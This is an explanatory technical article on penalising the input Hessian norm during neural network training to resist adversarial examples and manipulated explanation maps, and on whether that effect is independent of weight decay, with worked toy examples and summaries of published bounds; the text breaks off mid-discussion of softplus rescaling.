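# Penalising the Hessian norm in training as a defence against manipulated inputs, and its independence from weight decay

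## What are manipulated inputs, curvature and weight decay?

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each class the photograph might belong to. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that multiply signals between its layers, to lower the loss, a measure of error on the training examples. Even when the loss is low, the function can bend sharply near those examples. Where it does, a change to the input too small for a person to see can alter the network's prediction, or the explanation that a program computes for that prediction.

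A Hessian penalty is a term that engineers add to the loss to discourage such bending. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which also reduces bending because smaller weights curve the function less. A network trained with the Hessian penalty may therefore resist manipulation only because its weights are smaller, which weight decay could have achieved with almost no extra computation.

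### Attacks on the prediction and attacks on the explanation

A manipulated input is an input that an attacker or noise has changed slightly, so that the network's prediction or its explanation changes. The better-known kind is the adversarial example, which changes the predicted class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the idea precise in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by fixing a set of allowed changes in advance. For images, the set usually lets each pixel change by at most ε. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, no pixel changes by more than about 3 per cent of the range.

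That is enough to make an undefended network fail completely. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a normally trained network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 94.9 per cent of the original images correctly and 0.0 per cent of the attacked ones.

Other attacks target the explanation map, which scores each input feature by how much it mattered to the prediction. The simplest map is the gradient of the winning class's score with respect to the input, which gives the largest values to the pixels where a small change would move that score most. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that an attacker can change the map substantially without changing the predicted class. Their example was a doctor who examines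 whichever region of a pathology image the map highlights. Two images that look identical and get the same diagnosis could lead her to examine different regions. On 512 photographs from the ImageNet collection, random changes of size 8 left less than 30 per cent overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after, and deliberate attacks altered the maps more.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, objected that this attack kept only the winning label fixed. The class scores could still shift, so a changed map might faithfully reflect a changed output. Their own attack searches for an image whose map is close to a chosen target and whose class scores are all nearly unchanged. They used it to alter a photograph of a dog so that its map resembled the map of a cat. They attacked 100 images for each of six explanation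 methods. Every image kept its class, and the median change in the output was on the order of a thousandth.

Protecting a model's explanation does not necessarily protect its prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure the angle between the input change that most disturbs the explanation map and the one that most disturbs the prediction score. They concluded that the two changes can be at right angles to each other.

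### The gradient and the Hessian of a small function

A network with two inputs and one neuron can be written as f(x) = s(w·x), where w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and s is the activation function, which makes the network nonlinear. In this example, w = (1, 2), the input is (0, 0), and s has slope 1/2 and second derivative 1 at w·x = 0.

The input gradient consists of the first derivatives of f with respect to each input. By the chain rule, each entry is s′(w·x)·wᵢ, which gives (0.5, 1). The input Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, with entries s″(w·x)·wᵢwⱼ, so its rows are (1, 2) and (2, 4). Multiplying this matrix by a small change in the input gives, to a first approximation, the change in the gradient. For the change (0.01, 0.02), the product is (0.05, 0.10), so the gradient moves from (0.50, 1.00) to about (0.55, 1.10). A linear function has a Hessian of zero and the same gradient everywhere,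 so no attack can change its gradient map.

Two numbers commonly summarise the matrix. The Frobenius norm, called the Hessian norm from here on, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which here is √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 5. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature along the most sharply curved direction, which here is w, and it also equals 5. The two numbers are equal because this function curves in only one direction. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so its Hessian has 3,072 eigenvalues. If they all equalled 1, the largest eigenvalue would be 1 and the Hessian norm would be about 55.

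Weight decay can lower the Hessian norm by shrinking the weights. In the same function, halving both weights lowers the norm at this point from 5 to 1.25. The norm can also be lowered without changing the weights, since an activation with half the second derivative brings it down to 2.5.

Multiplying the whole output by a small constant also lowers the Hessian norm, but this is a trivial change that shrinks the gradient by the same factor and leaves the pattern of the explanation map as it was. Relative curvature, the Hessian norm divided by the norm of the input gradient, does not change under such rescaling.

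### ReLU and softplus

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at kinks. Inside each piece, the class scores are linear in the input, so the Hessian of the output is exactly zero. The second derivative does not exist on a kink, but the kinks fill no volume, so a randomly chosen input almost never lands on one.

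Zero curvature at a point does not protect a network if there is a kink nearby. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy network that adds two neurons: relu((x₁ + x₂)/√2) + relu((x₁ − x₂)/√2). At the input (0, 0.01), only the first neuron is active and the gradient is (0.71, 0.71). At (0, −0.01), only the second is active and the gradient is (0.71, −0.71). Both points have the same output and a Hessian of zero, but the second entry of the gradient changes sign between them.

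A penalty on the output Hessian of a ReLU network would thus have no effect. The usual remedy is softplus, a smooth version of ReLU with the formula (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βz)). It rounds off the kink in ReLU, and β sets how sharp the bend is (the neuron in the last section had β = 4). As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU. Its second derivative peaks at z = 0 with the value β/4, which is 2.5 for β = 10 and 0.25 for β = 1. According to *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), the input Hessian of a two-layer network depends directly on this second derivative.

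Attackers of explanations face the same obstacle as defenders, because they also need to know how the gradient changes with the input. Ghorbani's group and Dombrowski's group both computed their attacks on a copy of the network that used softplus in place of ReLU, and the resulting images still worked on the original.

### Three different Hessians

Researchers use different matrices to judge whether a network is "flat" or "smooth". Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) penalise the Hessian of the output, meaning the score of the winning class, with respect to the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalise the Hessian of the loss, also with respect to the input. In a ReLU network, the output Hessian is zero almost everywhere, but the loss Hessian can be nonzero because the loss is a curved function of the scores. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep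 Learning Interpretation* (2019) derives a closed formula for the loss Hessian in this case, which *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) writes as W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ, up to notation. Here p holds the predicted class probabilities and W the input gradients of the class scores. With two classes, the middle factor scales with q(1 − q), where q is the probability of one class. This is 0.25 when the classes are equally likely and about 0.01 when the network is 99 per cent confident in one of them. The loss Hessian can therefore shrink simply because the network has become more confident.

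The parameter Hessian holds second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights rather than the inputs, so it describes how much the loss rises when the weights are disturbed. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) defines flatness in parameter space, while *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) attributes robustness to a wide, flat plateau in input space. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) notes that the robustness literature uses the term in both senses. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) connect the two in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. They vary the second derivative of the activation, which contributes to the input Hessian, and explain the effect on robustness through the parameter Hessian.

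| Matrix | Function | Variables | In a ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output Hessian | score of the winning class | input | zero almost everywhere |
| Loss Hessian | loss on one example | input | generally not zero |
| Parameter Hessian | training loss | weights | generally not zero |

Evidence about flat minima is weak evidence about the Hessian penalty, because flatness concerns the parameter Hessian and the penalty acts on the input Hessian. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports a network whose parameter Hessian had a largest eigenvalue of 1,990. Scaling the weights up lowered it to 505 and scaling them down raised it to 7,936, with no effect on robustness. Rescaling that leaves the function unchanged cannot change the input Hessian. In a toy experiment, *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) found that networks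 of different sizes with the same decision boundary were equally robust to changes in the input but not to changes in the weights.

### Weight decay and the Hessian penalty

Ordinary training moves each weight w a small step against the derivative of the loss L. Weight decay adds a pull towards zero:

w → w − α(∂L/∂w + λw)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and λ is the strength of the decay. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, a weight unaffected by the loss would shrink by 0.005 per cent at each step, and by about 39 per cent over 10,000 steps. For weights that help to reduce the loss, the gradient of the loss counteracts the decay. In plain gradient descent, this rule is equivalent to adding λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss.

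The Hessian penalty instead adds ζ times the squared Hessian norm, summed over the training inputs, to the loss. ζ sets the strength of the penalty. Calculating the norm exactly takes a lot of computing time, so in practice researchers estimate it. Training can still change only the weights. It can reduce the penalty by shrinking them, or by rearranging them so that the function curves less while their overall size stays the same.

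### Measuring resistance

To compare two explanation maps, u for the original input and v for the changed one, researchers often use the Pearson correlation coefficient, or PCC. They subtract from each map its own mean, multiply the two results entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two maps' lengths after the subtraction:

PCC = Σ(uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / (√Σ(uᵢ − ū)² · √Σ(vᵢ − v̄)²)

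A PCC of 1 means the same pattern, and a value near 0 means no linear relation. PCC ignores overall scale, so it does not simply track the Hessian norm. In the extreme case of the single neuron above, the gradient always points along w, so PCC stays at 1 however sharply the function bends. The pattern can change only if the network has at least two neurons that respond to different directions.

Attacks on the prediction usually use projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as the standard benchmark attack. The attacker starts at the original image or a random point near it and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker then moves every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, brings any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and repeats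 the process from the resulting image.

Repeated steps matter because a gradient describes the loss only locally, and on a sharply curved loss it soon becomes inaccurate as the input changes. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with ε = 4, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that accuracy was 38.0 per cent under a one-step attack and 0.2 per cent under PGD with 20 steps. PGD can still miss harmful inputs if a defence distorts the gradients that guide the attack without removing those inputs, a failure known as gradient masking. Yu and colleagues therefore evaluate with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of varied attacks that they call the community standard.

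PGD is also the attack usually used in adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs that an attack has altered to raise the loss. Researchers most often judge other defences by comparing them with adversarial training.

### What "independently" can mean

The claim that the Hessian penalty works independently of weight decay has three readings, and each calls for its own evidence.

Independence from weight decay can be a claim about mechanism, namely that the protection does not come from smaller weights. To test this, one can raise the Hessian penalty strength ζ at a fixed weight decay strength λ and record the Hessian norm, the weight norm (the size of the weight matrices, usually averaged over layers) and the robustness. If the Hessian norm falls steeply while the weight norm stays nearly constant, that supports the claim. A stricter test compares the penalised network with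 one that reached the same weight norm through weight decay alone. If the two resist manipulation equally well, the weights are enough to explain the protection. Dombrowski and colleagues concluded in their 2020 paper that the penalty does not help merely by shrinking the weights.

An engineer who already uses weight decay will care more about the added benefit of the Hessian penalty. The test is whether the penalty makes a network with a well-chosen weight decay coefficient λ more robust at a similar accuracy. A gain over a network with too little weight decay would not show an added benefit, since a larger λ might have produced the same gain.

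Finally, the claim can mean that the penalty works without weight decay. To test this, one sets λ = 0 and compares networks trained with and without the penalty. A positive result would not show how the penalty works, because the penalty can shrink the weights by itself. In the one-neuron example, the Hessian norm is the second derivative of the activation times the squared length of w, and training can reduce either factor. The result also would not show that the penalty adds anything to weight decay, which might already provide the same protection.

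## Why should low curvature protect a network?

All three readings of the claim assume that a network with lower curvature is harder to manipulate. Two mathematical arguments support this assumption, one about explanation maps and one about predictions. They use different Hessians, and both rely on conditions that a penalty at the training inputs cannot guarantee.

### How far an explanation map can move

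Let h = ∇g be the gradient map of the winning class's score g. Adding up the changes that the Hessian of g gives for many tiny steps yields the total change in h between the original input x and the manipulated input x′. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues wrote this sum as an integral along a path γ(t) from x to x′:

h(x′) − h(x) = ∫ H(γ(t)) γ̇(t) dt

Here γ̇(t) is the path's velocity, the direction and speed at which it moves through input space. A matrix cannot stretch a vector by more than its Frobenius norm, so each step changes the map by at most the Hessian norm times the length of the step. If the Hessian norm never exceeds some number H*, it follows that

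‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ≤ H* · L(γ), with L(γ) = ∫ ‖γ̇(t)‖ dt

L(γ) is the length of the path. (The paper's formula for it omits the dot over γ, evidently a misprint.) The shortest path between the two inputs is a straight line, so the map can change by at most H* times the distance between them.

For the single neuron in the last section, with w = (1, 2) and β = 4, the Hessian norm is at most 5. The input change (0.01, 0.02) has length 0.0224, so the gradient can move by at most 0.112. It actually moves by 0.111. The input change (0.02, −0.01) has the same length and bound, but it leaves w·x at zero, so the gradient does not move. Reducing the bound therefore limits how far the gradient can move, but the actual movement may already have been far below the bound.

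For very small changes to the input, an attacker who chooses the best direction moves the map by the length of the change times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian. Weak Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value moves the map by a root-mean-square distance of σ times the Hessian norm. The Hessian norm therefore measures the effect of weak noise directly, but gives only an upper bound on the effect of a deliberate attack. For example, if one network has 3,072 eigenvalues equal to 1 and another has a single eigenvalue of 20 and the rest zero, the second has the lower Hessian norm (20 against 55), but an attacker can move its map 20 times as far with a change of the same length.

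Dombrowski and colleagues had proved an earlier version of the bound in 2019. It covered only manipulated inputs with exactly the same score as the original, which form a surface in input space. The gradient is perpendicular to that surface, so its direction can change quickly only where the surface bends sharply. Provided the gradient stays away from zero, the change in direction is at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance between the two inputs along the surface. That distance can be much longer than the straight line between them.

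The 2020 version allows the score to change and needs no condition on the gradient. However, it limits the absolute change in the gradient rather than the change in its direction, so merely rescaling the score can lower the absolute change.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) restated the 2019 result using the graph of the score, the surface formed by plotting the score as a height above each input. They gave each curvature of the graph as an eigenvalue of the Hessian divided by √(1 + ‖∇g‖²), inferred that a smaller largest eigenvalue gives steadier maps under infinitesimal changes, and treated the graph as locally equivalent to the surface of equal score. The formula is in general only an upper limit on the curvature, because a step up the slope is longer on the graph than in the input. The single neuron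 is a counterexample to the equivalence. Its inputs of equal score lie on a straight line, which has no curvature, but its graph bends along the gradient. The correct divisor in that direction is (1 + ‖∇g‖²)^(3/2), so the graph's curvature at the example input is 5/3.375, or about 1.5. The pattern of the neuron's map never changes, which matches the zero curvature of the straight line.

These arguments apply to gradient maps. Some users of transformers instead explain the output with attention weights, which show how strongly the network draws on each part of the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that curvature in the input does not determine how stable these attention maps are when the network uses standard softmax attention, and that methods for stabilising gradient maps often did not work for attention maps.

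### Curvature between the data points

In the bound on explanations, H* must bound the Hessian norm along the whole path from the original input to the manipulated one. Dombrowski and colleagues stated this condition for every possible input. But their penalty sums the squared Hessian norm only at the training inputs, and they described its effect as reducing curvature "locally at the data points".

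The two-neuron toy network from the last section shows how much this can matter. If its ReLUs are replaced with softplus, an input moving from (0, 0.01) to (0, −0.01), a distance of 0.02, passes halfway through (0, 0), where both neurons bend most sharply.

| β | Hessian norm at the start | Hessian norm halfway | Largest change the bound allows | Actual change in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
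| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 31 | 35 | 0.7 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 354 | 7.1 | 1.41 |

From β = 1 to β = 100, the Hessian norm at the starting point is a fairly good guide to how much the gradient changes along the path. At β = 1,000 the norm is lower than at β = 10, yet the gradient changes 28 times as much, because the bend is so narrow that the starting point lies outside it. Measuring curvature only at the starting point would rank these two networks in the wrong order. ReLU is the extreme case, with a Hessian norm of zero at the starting point and the same gradient change of 1.41.

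The path integral still works for ReLU. In an appendix, Dombrowski and colleagues treat the second derivative at a kink as an infinitely narrow spike with a finite area. The integral then becomes a sum of jumps, one for each kink that the path crosses. The problem is that curvature measured at a single point may not represent the neighbourhood.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing the gradients at two inputs a finite distance apart, instead of computing the exact Hessian at one. In the ReLU version of the toy network, dividing the change in the gradient by the distance of 0.02 gives about 71, while the exact Hessian is zero. The comparison can still miss a bend that lies further away or in another direction.

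Only experiments can show how likely training is to leave sharp bends between the data points. A softplus neuron with moderate β can bend sharply only if its incoming weights are large, so limiting the weights also limits the curvature at inputs where the penalty was not evaluated. This suggests that weight decay could complement the Hessian penalty, though the bound alone cannot show that it does in a trained network.

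### How far a prediction is from failing

The argument about predictions uses the Hessian of the loss rather than of the score. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues considered a two-class classifier and an input x that it classifies correctly. The prediction fails when the loss ℓ reaches a threshold t, which is ln 2, or about 0.69, for the usual log-loss. The loss margin c = t − ℓ(x) is how much an attacker has to raise the loss.

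They then assumed that near x the loss follows a quadratic function. For a small change r,

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·r + ½ rᵀHr

where g now stands for the gradient of the loss and H for its Hessian. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, assumed not to be negative, and u the direction in which the loss has that curvature. Their Theorem 1 brackets the length of r*, the smallest change that fools the classifier:

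(‖g‖/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1)

The lower bound comes from the worst case. A change of length r can raise the linear part of the loss by at most ‖g‖r and the quadratic part by at most ½νr². The two together must reach c to fool the classifier, so r must be at least the solution of ‖g‖r + ½νr² = c, which is the left-hand side. The upper bound is the length of change needed by one particular attack, which moves along u in the direction that also raises the linear part of the loss. The best attack cannot need a longer change than this one.

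Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues illustrated the effect of curvature by setting ‖g‖ = 1, c = 1 and g·u = 0.5.

| Largest eigenvalue ν | Lower bound on ‖r*‖ | Upper bound on ‖r*‖ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Both bounds fall as ν rises. This result is stronger than the one for explanations, because the upper bound proves that a small change is enough for an attack to succeed when the loss is sharply curved, at least within the quadratic model. At ν = 0, no change shorter than 1 can work, while at ν = 10 an attacker is certain to succeed with a change of length 0.40. When ν is large, both bounds approach √(2c/ν), and the gradient has little effect on them.

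At low curvature, the distance to failure depends strongly on the gradient. If the loss is exactly linear, this distance is c/‖g‖, so a network with no curvature but a large gradient can be less safe than one with more curvature and a small gradient. An attacker needs a change of only 0.1 when the gradient has norm 10 and there is no curvature, but at least 0.36 when the gradient has norm 1 and ν = 10.

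A small gradient is no guarantee either, since, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn, it may only mask harmful inputs from gradient-based attacks.

The bound also depends on the margin, and training changes all of these quantities together. Suppose a penalty lowers ν from 10 to 1 but makes the network less confident, so that c drops from 1 to 0.4. The lower bound then falls slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34, despite the reduced curvature. Reducing curvature must also hurt eventually, since a network with none is linear and cannot fit most tasks. Yu and colleagues found that adversarial training gave the best robustness when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, with worse results on either side.

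### How tight the bracket is

The two bounds coincide when the gradient points along u, because then |g·u| = ‖g‖. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this alignment on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images as |g·u|/‖g‖, which is 1 for parallel directions. The average was 0.43 for a normally trained network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, in which they trained the finished network on adversarial examples for a few more passes through the data. For two random directions in a space of this size, the value would typically be about 0.02.

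With ‖g‖ = c = ν = 1, the upper bound is 43 per cent above the lower one at an alignment of 0.43, and 6 per cent above it at 0.90. The bounds are thus fairly tight for the fine-tuned network and looser for the original. However, the gap depends on the alignment at each image, which may be poor for some images even when the average is high. Even tight bounds can both be wrong if the quadratic approximation is wrong.

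Some of the alignment may come from the loss function rather than from the network. With two classes, let m be the score of the correct class minus the other score, and p the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The Hessian of the log-loss then splits into two terms:

H = p(1 − p)·∇m∇mᵀ − (1 − p)·∇²m

The first term has curvature only along ∇m, which is parallel to the loss gradient. If m is linear near x, the second term vanishes and the alignment is exactly 1. If fine-tuning made the scores more nearly linear, we would expect the alignment to rise, as it did from 0.43 to 0.90, although the simple formula does not apply exactly to CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

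In the same split, a penalty on the Hessian of the score acts on ∇²m, and so directly affects only the second term. The first term depends on the size of the score's gradient, so a network can have very stable gradient maps and still have a curved loss.

Mehrpanah and colleagues drop the term with ∇²m, partly because its factor, 1 − p, is close to zero for a confident prediction. But the factor in front of the other term shrinks just as fast. At p = 0.99, 1 − p is 0.0100 and the other factor is 0.0099, so confidence alone does not make either term negligible relative to the other.

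### When the quadratic approximation fails

The approximation can fail even for a linear classifier with a single input. Suppose m = x, so that the class changes at x = 0. At x = 4.6, the classifier is 99 per cent confident, the loss has a gradient of size 0.01 and a second derivative of 0.0099, and c is 0.683. Theorem 1 then gives a distance to failure of 10.8, with both bounds equal. The true distance is 4.6, less than half the supposed lower bound. The bound is too large because the loss is nearly flat where the classifier is confident and curves more strongly closer to the boundary.

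The error disappears if the largest eigenvalue stays at or below ν at every input an attacker could pass through, not just at the starting point. By Taylor's theorem, the loss then cannot rise faster than in the worst case above, so the lower bound holds without approximation. In the example, the second derivative of the loss never exceeds 0.25, and the formula with ν = 0.25 gives a correct but conservative bound of 2.3.

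*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) builds a defence on this principle. It derives an efficiently computable bound on the eigenvalues of a deep network's Hessian and uses it to certify a distance within which no change to the input can alter the predicted class. Under conditions that can be checked, the method also finds the closest point on the decision boundary. The certificate relies on a limit on curvature over a region, which a low Hessian norm at the training inputs does not provide.

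Comparing one-step and many-step attacks gives indirect evidence of how good a local approximation is for ordinary networks without a certificate. If the loss is nearly linear, a one-step attack should do almost as well as one with many steps. With pixel changes of up to 4, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the fine-tuned network had an accuracy of 61.0 per cent under a one-step attack and 56.9 per cent under 20 steps of PGD. The undefended network, as the last section reported, kept some accuracy under one step and almost none under 20. The local approximation therefore seems reasonable for a network that is already robust and poor for an undefended one, where an engineer would most like to predict the benefit of lowering curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' own curvature penalty fell slightly short of adversarial training, and they named effects beyond the second order and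 poorly chosen settings as possible reasons.

The theorem also gives a weaker guarantee against attacks that limit the change in each pixel, because it measures the Euclidean length of a change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that one can convert between the two measures, but the conversion greatly weakens the guarantee when an image has many values. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε produces a change of length about 55ε, so a guarantee for every change up to length R covers per-pixel changes only up to about R/55 if the attacker may alter the whole image.

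## Can curvature fall without the weights shrinking?

In principle, curvature can fall while the weights keep their size. If it could not, the Hessian penalty could protect a network only by shrinking its weights. Small weights force the curvature to be low, but a network with large weights can also have low curvature. The weight norm is also partly arbitrary, because networks with very different weights can compute exactly the same function.

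### How weights limit curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues derived an upper limit on the Hessian norm of a fully connected network, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Let L be the number of layers, ‖Wₗ‖ the Frobenius norm of the weight matrix in layer l, S₁ the largest slope of the activation and S₂ its largest second derivative. Their Theorem 1 is

‖H‖ ≤ S₂ · Σₘ S₁^(L+m−2) · (‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖Wₘ‖²) · (‖Wₘ₊₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖)

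where m runs from 1 to L. For softplus, S₁ = 1 and S₂ = β/4.

Each term accounts for the curvature from one layer. When the output is differentiated twice, the term for layer m contains the second derivative of that layer's activation and only first derivatives from the other layers. The norms up to layer m are squared because both derivatives pass through those layers. Later layers only carry the result to the output, so their norms appear once. For two softplus layers with β = 10 and weight norms of 2 and 1, the limit is 2.5 × (4 + 4) = 20. Halving both norms lowers it to about 1.9.

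The effect of small changes in the weights grows with depth. In a six-layer network, each term in the limit multiplies 7 to 12 weight norms, so shrinking every matrix by 10 per cent lowers the limit by 52 to 72 per cent. If the actual curvature follows the limit, a modest fall in the weight norm could account for a large fall in the Hessian norm.

The limit in Theorem 1 can lie far above the actual Hessian norm, so the theorem does not imply that low curvature requires small weights. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Dombrowski and colleagues trained had β = 10 and an average weight norm of 11.2. If each of its six layers had this norm, the limit would be around 10¹³, but they measured a Hessian norm of 92. The network was also convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small filters at every position in the image. A convolution is equivalent to multiplying by a large matrix that repeats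 each filter weight, and Theorem 1 uses the norm of that matrix. In the first layer, each weight repeats about 1,000 times, which makes the matrix's norm about 32 times that of the filters.

The limit is loose because it combines the worst case from every layer. It treats every activation as being at its sharpest point and every weight matrix as stretching its input as much as its Frobenius norm allows. It also adds up the bends of different neurons as if they never cancelled, though cancellation can remove curvature completely. For example, softplus(z) − softplus(−z) equals z for every β, so two neurons with weights of any size can bend sharply at the same place in opposite directions and add up to a straight line.

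### Kinks in a ReLU network

Theorem 1 gives no finite limit for ReLU, because β/4 grows without end as softplus approaches it. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, which limits the change in the gradient map directly. It follows a path from the original input x to the manipulated input x′ along which the output stays constant. The gradient of a ReLU network changes only where the path crosses a kink, and for K crossings

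‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² ≤ K · ‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖W_L‖²

In the two-neuron toy network from the earlier sections, the path from (0, 0.01) to (0, −0.01) along which the output stays constant crosses two kinks. The squared weight norm is 2 in each layer, so the map can change by at most √(2 × 2 × 2), or 2.83, and it actually changes by 1.41.

The factor K is not needed. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all routes from the input to the output. A route contributes the product of its weights if every neuron on it is active, and zero otherwise. Between any two inputs, each route can switch on, switch off or stay the same. The gradient's total change therefore cannot exceed the product of the weight norms, which is 2 in the example, however many kinks the path crosses and whether or not the output changes.

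Weight decay thus limits how far a ReLU network's gradient map can move in absolute terms, as Dombrowski and colleagues concluded. It does not necessarily make the map's pattern more stable. Halving all the weights in the toy network divides every gradient by four, so the change between the two points falls from 1.41 to 0.35, but the map's second entry still changes sign.

### Lowering the curvature of one neuron

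A single softplus neuron with one input shows several ways to reduce curvature. Let g(x) = v·softplus(wx + b). Its second derivative is at most |v|w²β/4 in magnitude, and it reaches this maximum where wx + b = 0. With v = 1, w = 2 and β = 10, the maximum is 10. Suppose a training input lies at that point.

| Change to the neuron | Curvature at the training input | Highest curvature anywhere | Slope at the training input | Relative curvature there |
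|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Halve v and w | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Lower β to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change b so that wx + b = 1 | 0.002 | 10 | 2 | 0.001 |
| Change b so that wx + b = −1 | 0.002 | 10 | 0.0001 | 20 |

Weight decay reduces curvature through the change shown in the second row. Lowering β reduces curvature even more here without changing the weights, but engineers usually fix β before training, so the Hessian penalty cannot change it.

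However, training with the penalty can change b, which almost eliminates the curvature at the training input without altering either weight. If b changes so that wx + b = 1, the bend is as sharp as before but is now 0.5 away from the training input. The slope is 2 at the training input, 1 at the bend and close to 0 a little further on. An attacker who can change x by 0.5 or more can still reach the bend. A low Hessian norm alongside large weights may therefore reflect sharp bends between the training inputs, the problem described in the last section, rather than a smoother function.

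### The cost of a bend under weight decay

In at least one simple case, weight decay is indifferent to where a bend lies and how sharp it is. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, studied ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and an unlimited number of neurons. They asked how small half the sum of the squared weights can be if the network has to compute a given function f. The biases do not count towards the sum, so moving a bend costs nothing. They proved that the minimum is

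max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

The integral is the total change in slope along the line, counting increases and decreases alike. The other quantity adds the slopes at the two far ends, and it matters mainly for functions that are steep but nearly straight.

The integral appears because each hidden ReLU neuron adds one kink, where the slope changes by |vw|. For a given product vw, the weight penalty (v² + w²)/2 is smallest when |v| = |w|, where it equals |vw|. The minimum penalty for a set of kinks is therefore the total change in slope they produce. The slope of the softplus neuron in the table rises from 0 on the far left to 2 on the far right, so computing its function with ReLU neurons requires a penalty of at least 2. Lowering β or moving the bend leaves this minimum at 2, while halving v and w reduces it to 0.5.

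The Hessian penalty depends on how concentrated a bend is. If the slope rises by 2 over an interval of length 0.1, the curvature there is 20, and a training input inside the interval adds 400 to the squared Hessian norm. If the slope rises by the same amount over an interval of length 1, the curvature is 2 and the input adds 4. The minimum weight-decay penalty is the same in both cases, so in this setting the squared curvature at the training inputs can fall by a factor of 100 without any reduction in the weights the function requires.

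Savarese and colleagues observed this freedom when they trained two networks, one with 20 hidden neurons and one with 100, on the same 10 points with very weak weight decay. Both reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but learned different functions, because a gradual change of slope has no higher cost than an abrupt one.

Weight decay can favour bends at the training inputs, which are the worst places for an explanation map. Savarese and colleagues showed that, for any finite training set, at least one of the best solutions consists of straight pieces that meet at training inputs. According to *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023), weight decay favours functions whose second derivative is sparse, meaning that it is zero except at a few kinks, where the gradient jumps. A smooth network that imitated such a function would have its highest curvature where the Hessian penalty measures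 it, so the two penalties could favour different functions.

The exact formula holds only for a single input. For several inputs, Savarese and colleagues conjectured a similar formula based on the integral of the Hessian's nuclear norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its eigenvalues.

### The same function with different weights

Weights of different sizes can compute the same function. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weight by c leaves its function unchanged, because relu(cz) = c·relu(z). For example, a neuron with outgoing weight v = 1 and incoming weight w = 2 computes the same function as one with v = 0.1 and w = 20. The squared weights sum to 5 for the first neuron and about 400 for the second, but both have the same input gradients, kinks and responses to an attack.

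Weight decay removes this ambiguity by favouring the version with the smallest sum of squares, which is 4, reached when v and w both have absolute value √2. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves a general form of this for networks with one hidden layer. As the strength of the weight penalty goes to zero, the best solutions approach only the smallest-norm weights among those that minimise the original objective. When λ is exactly zero, the loss no longer fixes the balance between layers, so the norm can change while the function stays the same. Comparing weight norms is therefore less informative for networks trained without weight decay.

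A path norm avoids the problem. It multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path through the network and sums the products, so scaling one layer up and the next down by the same factor doesn't change it. *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, for sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, training with weight decay solves the same problem over functions as training with a path-norm penalty.

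For softplus, the rescaling also changes β. Dombrowski and colleagues give the identity

softplus_β₁(z) = (β₂/β₁) · softplus_β₂((β₁/β₂)·z)

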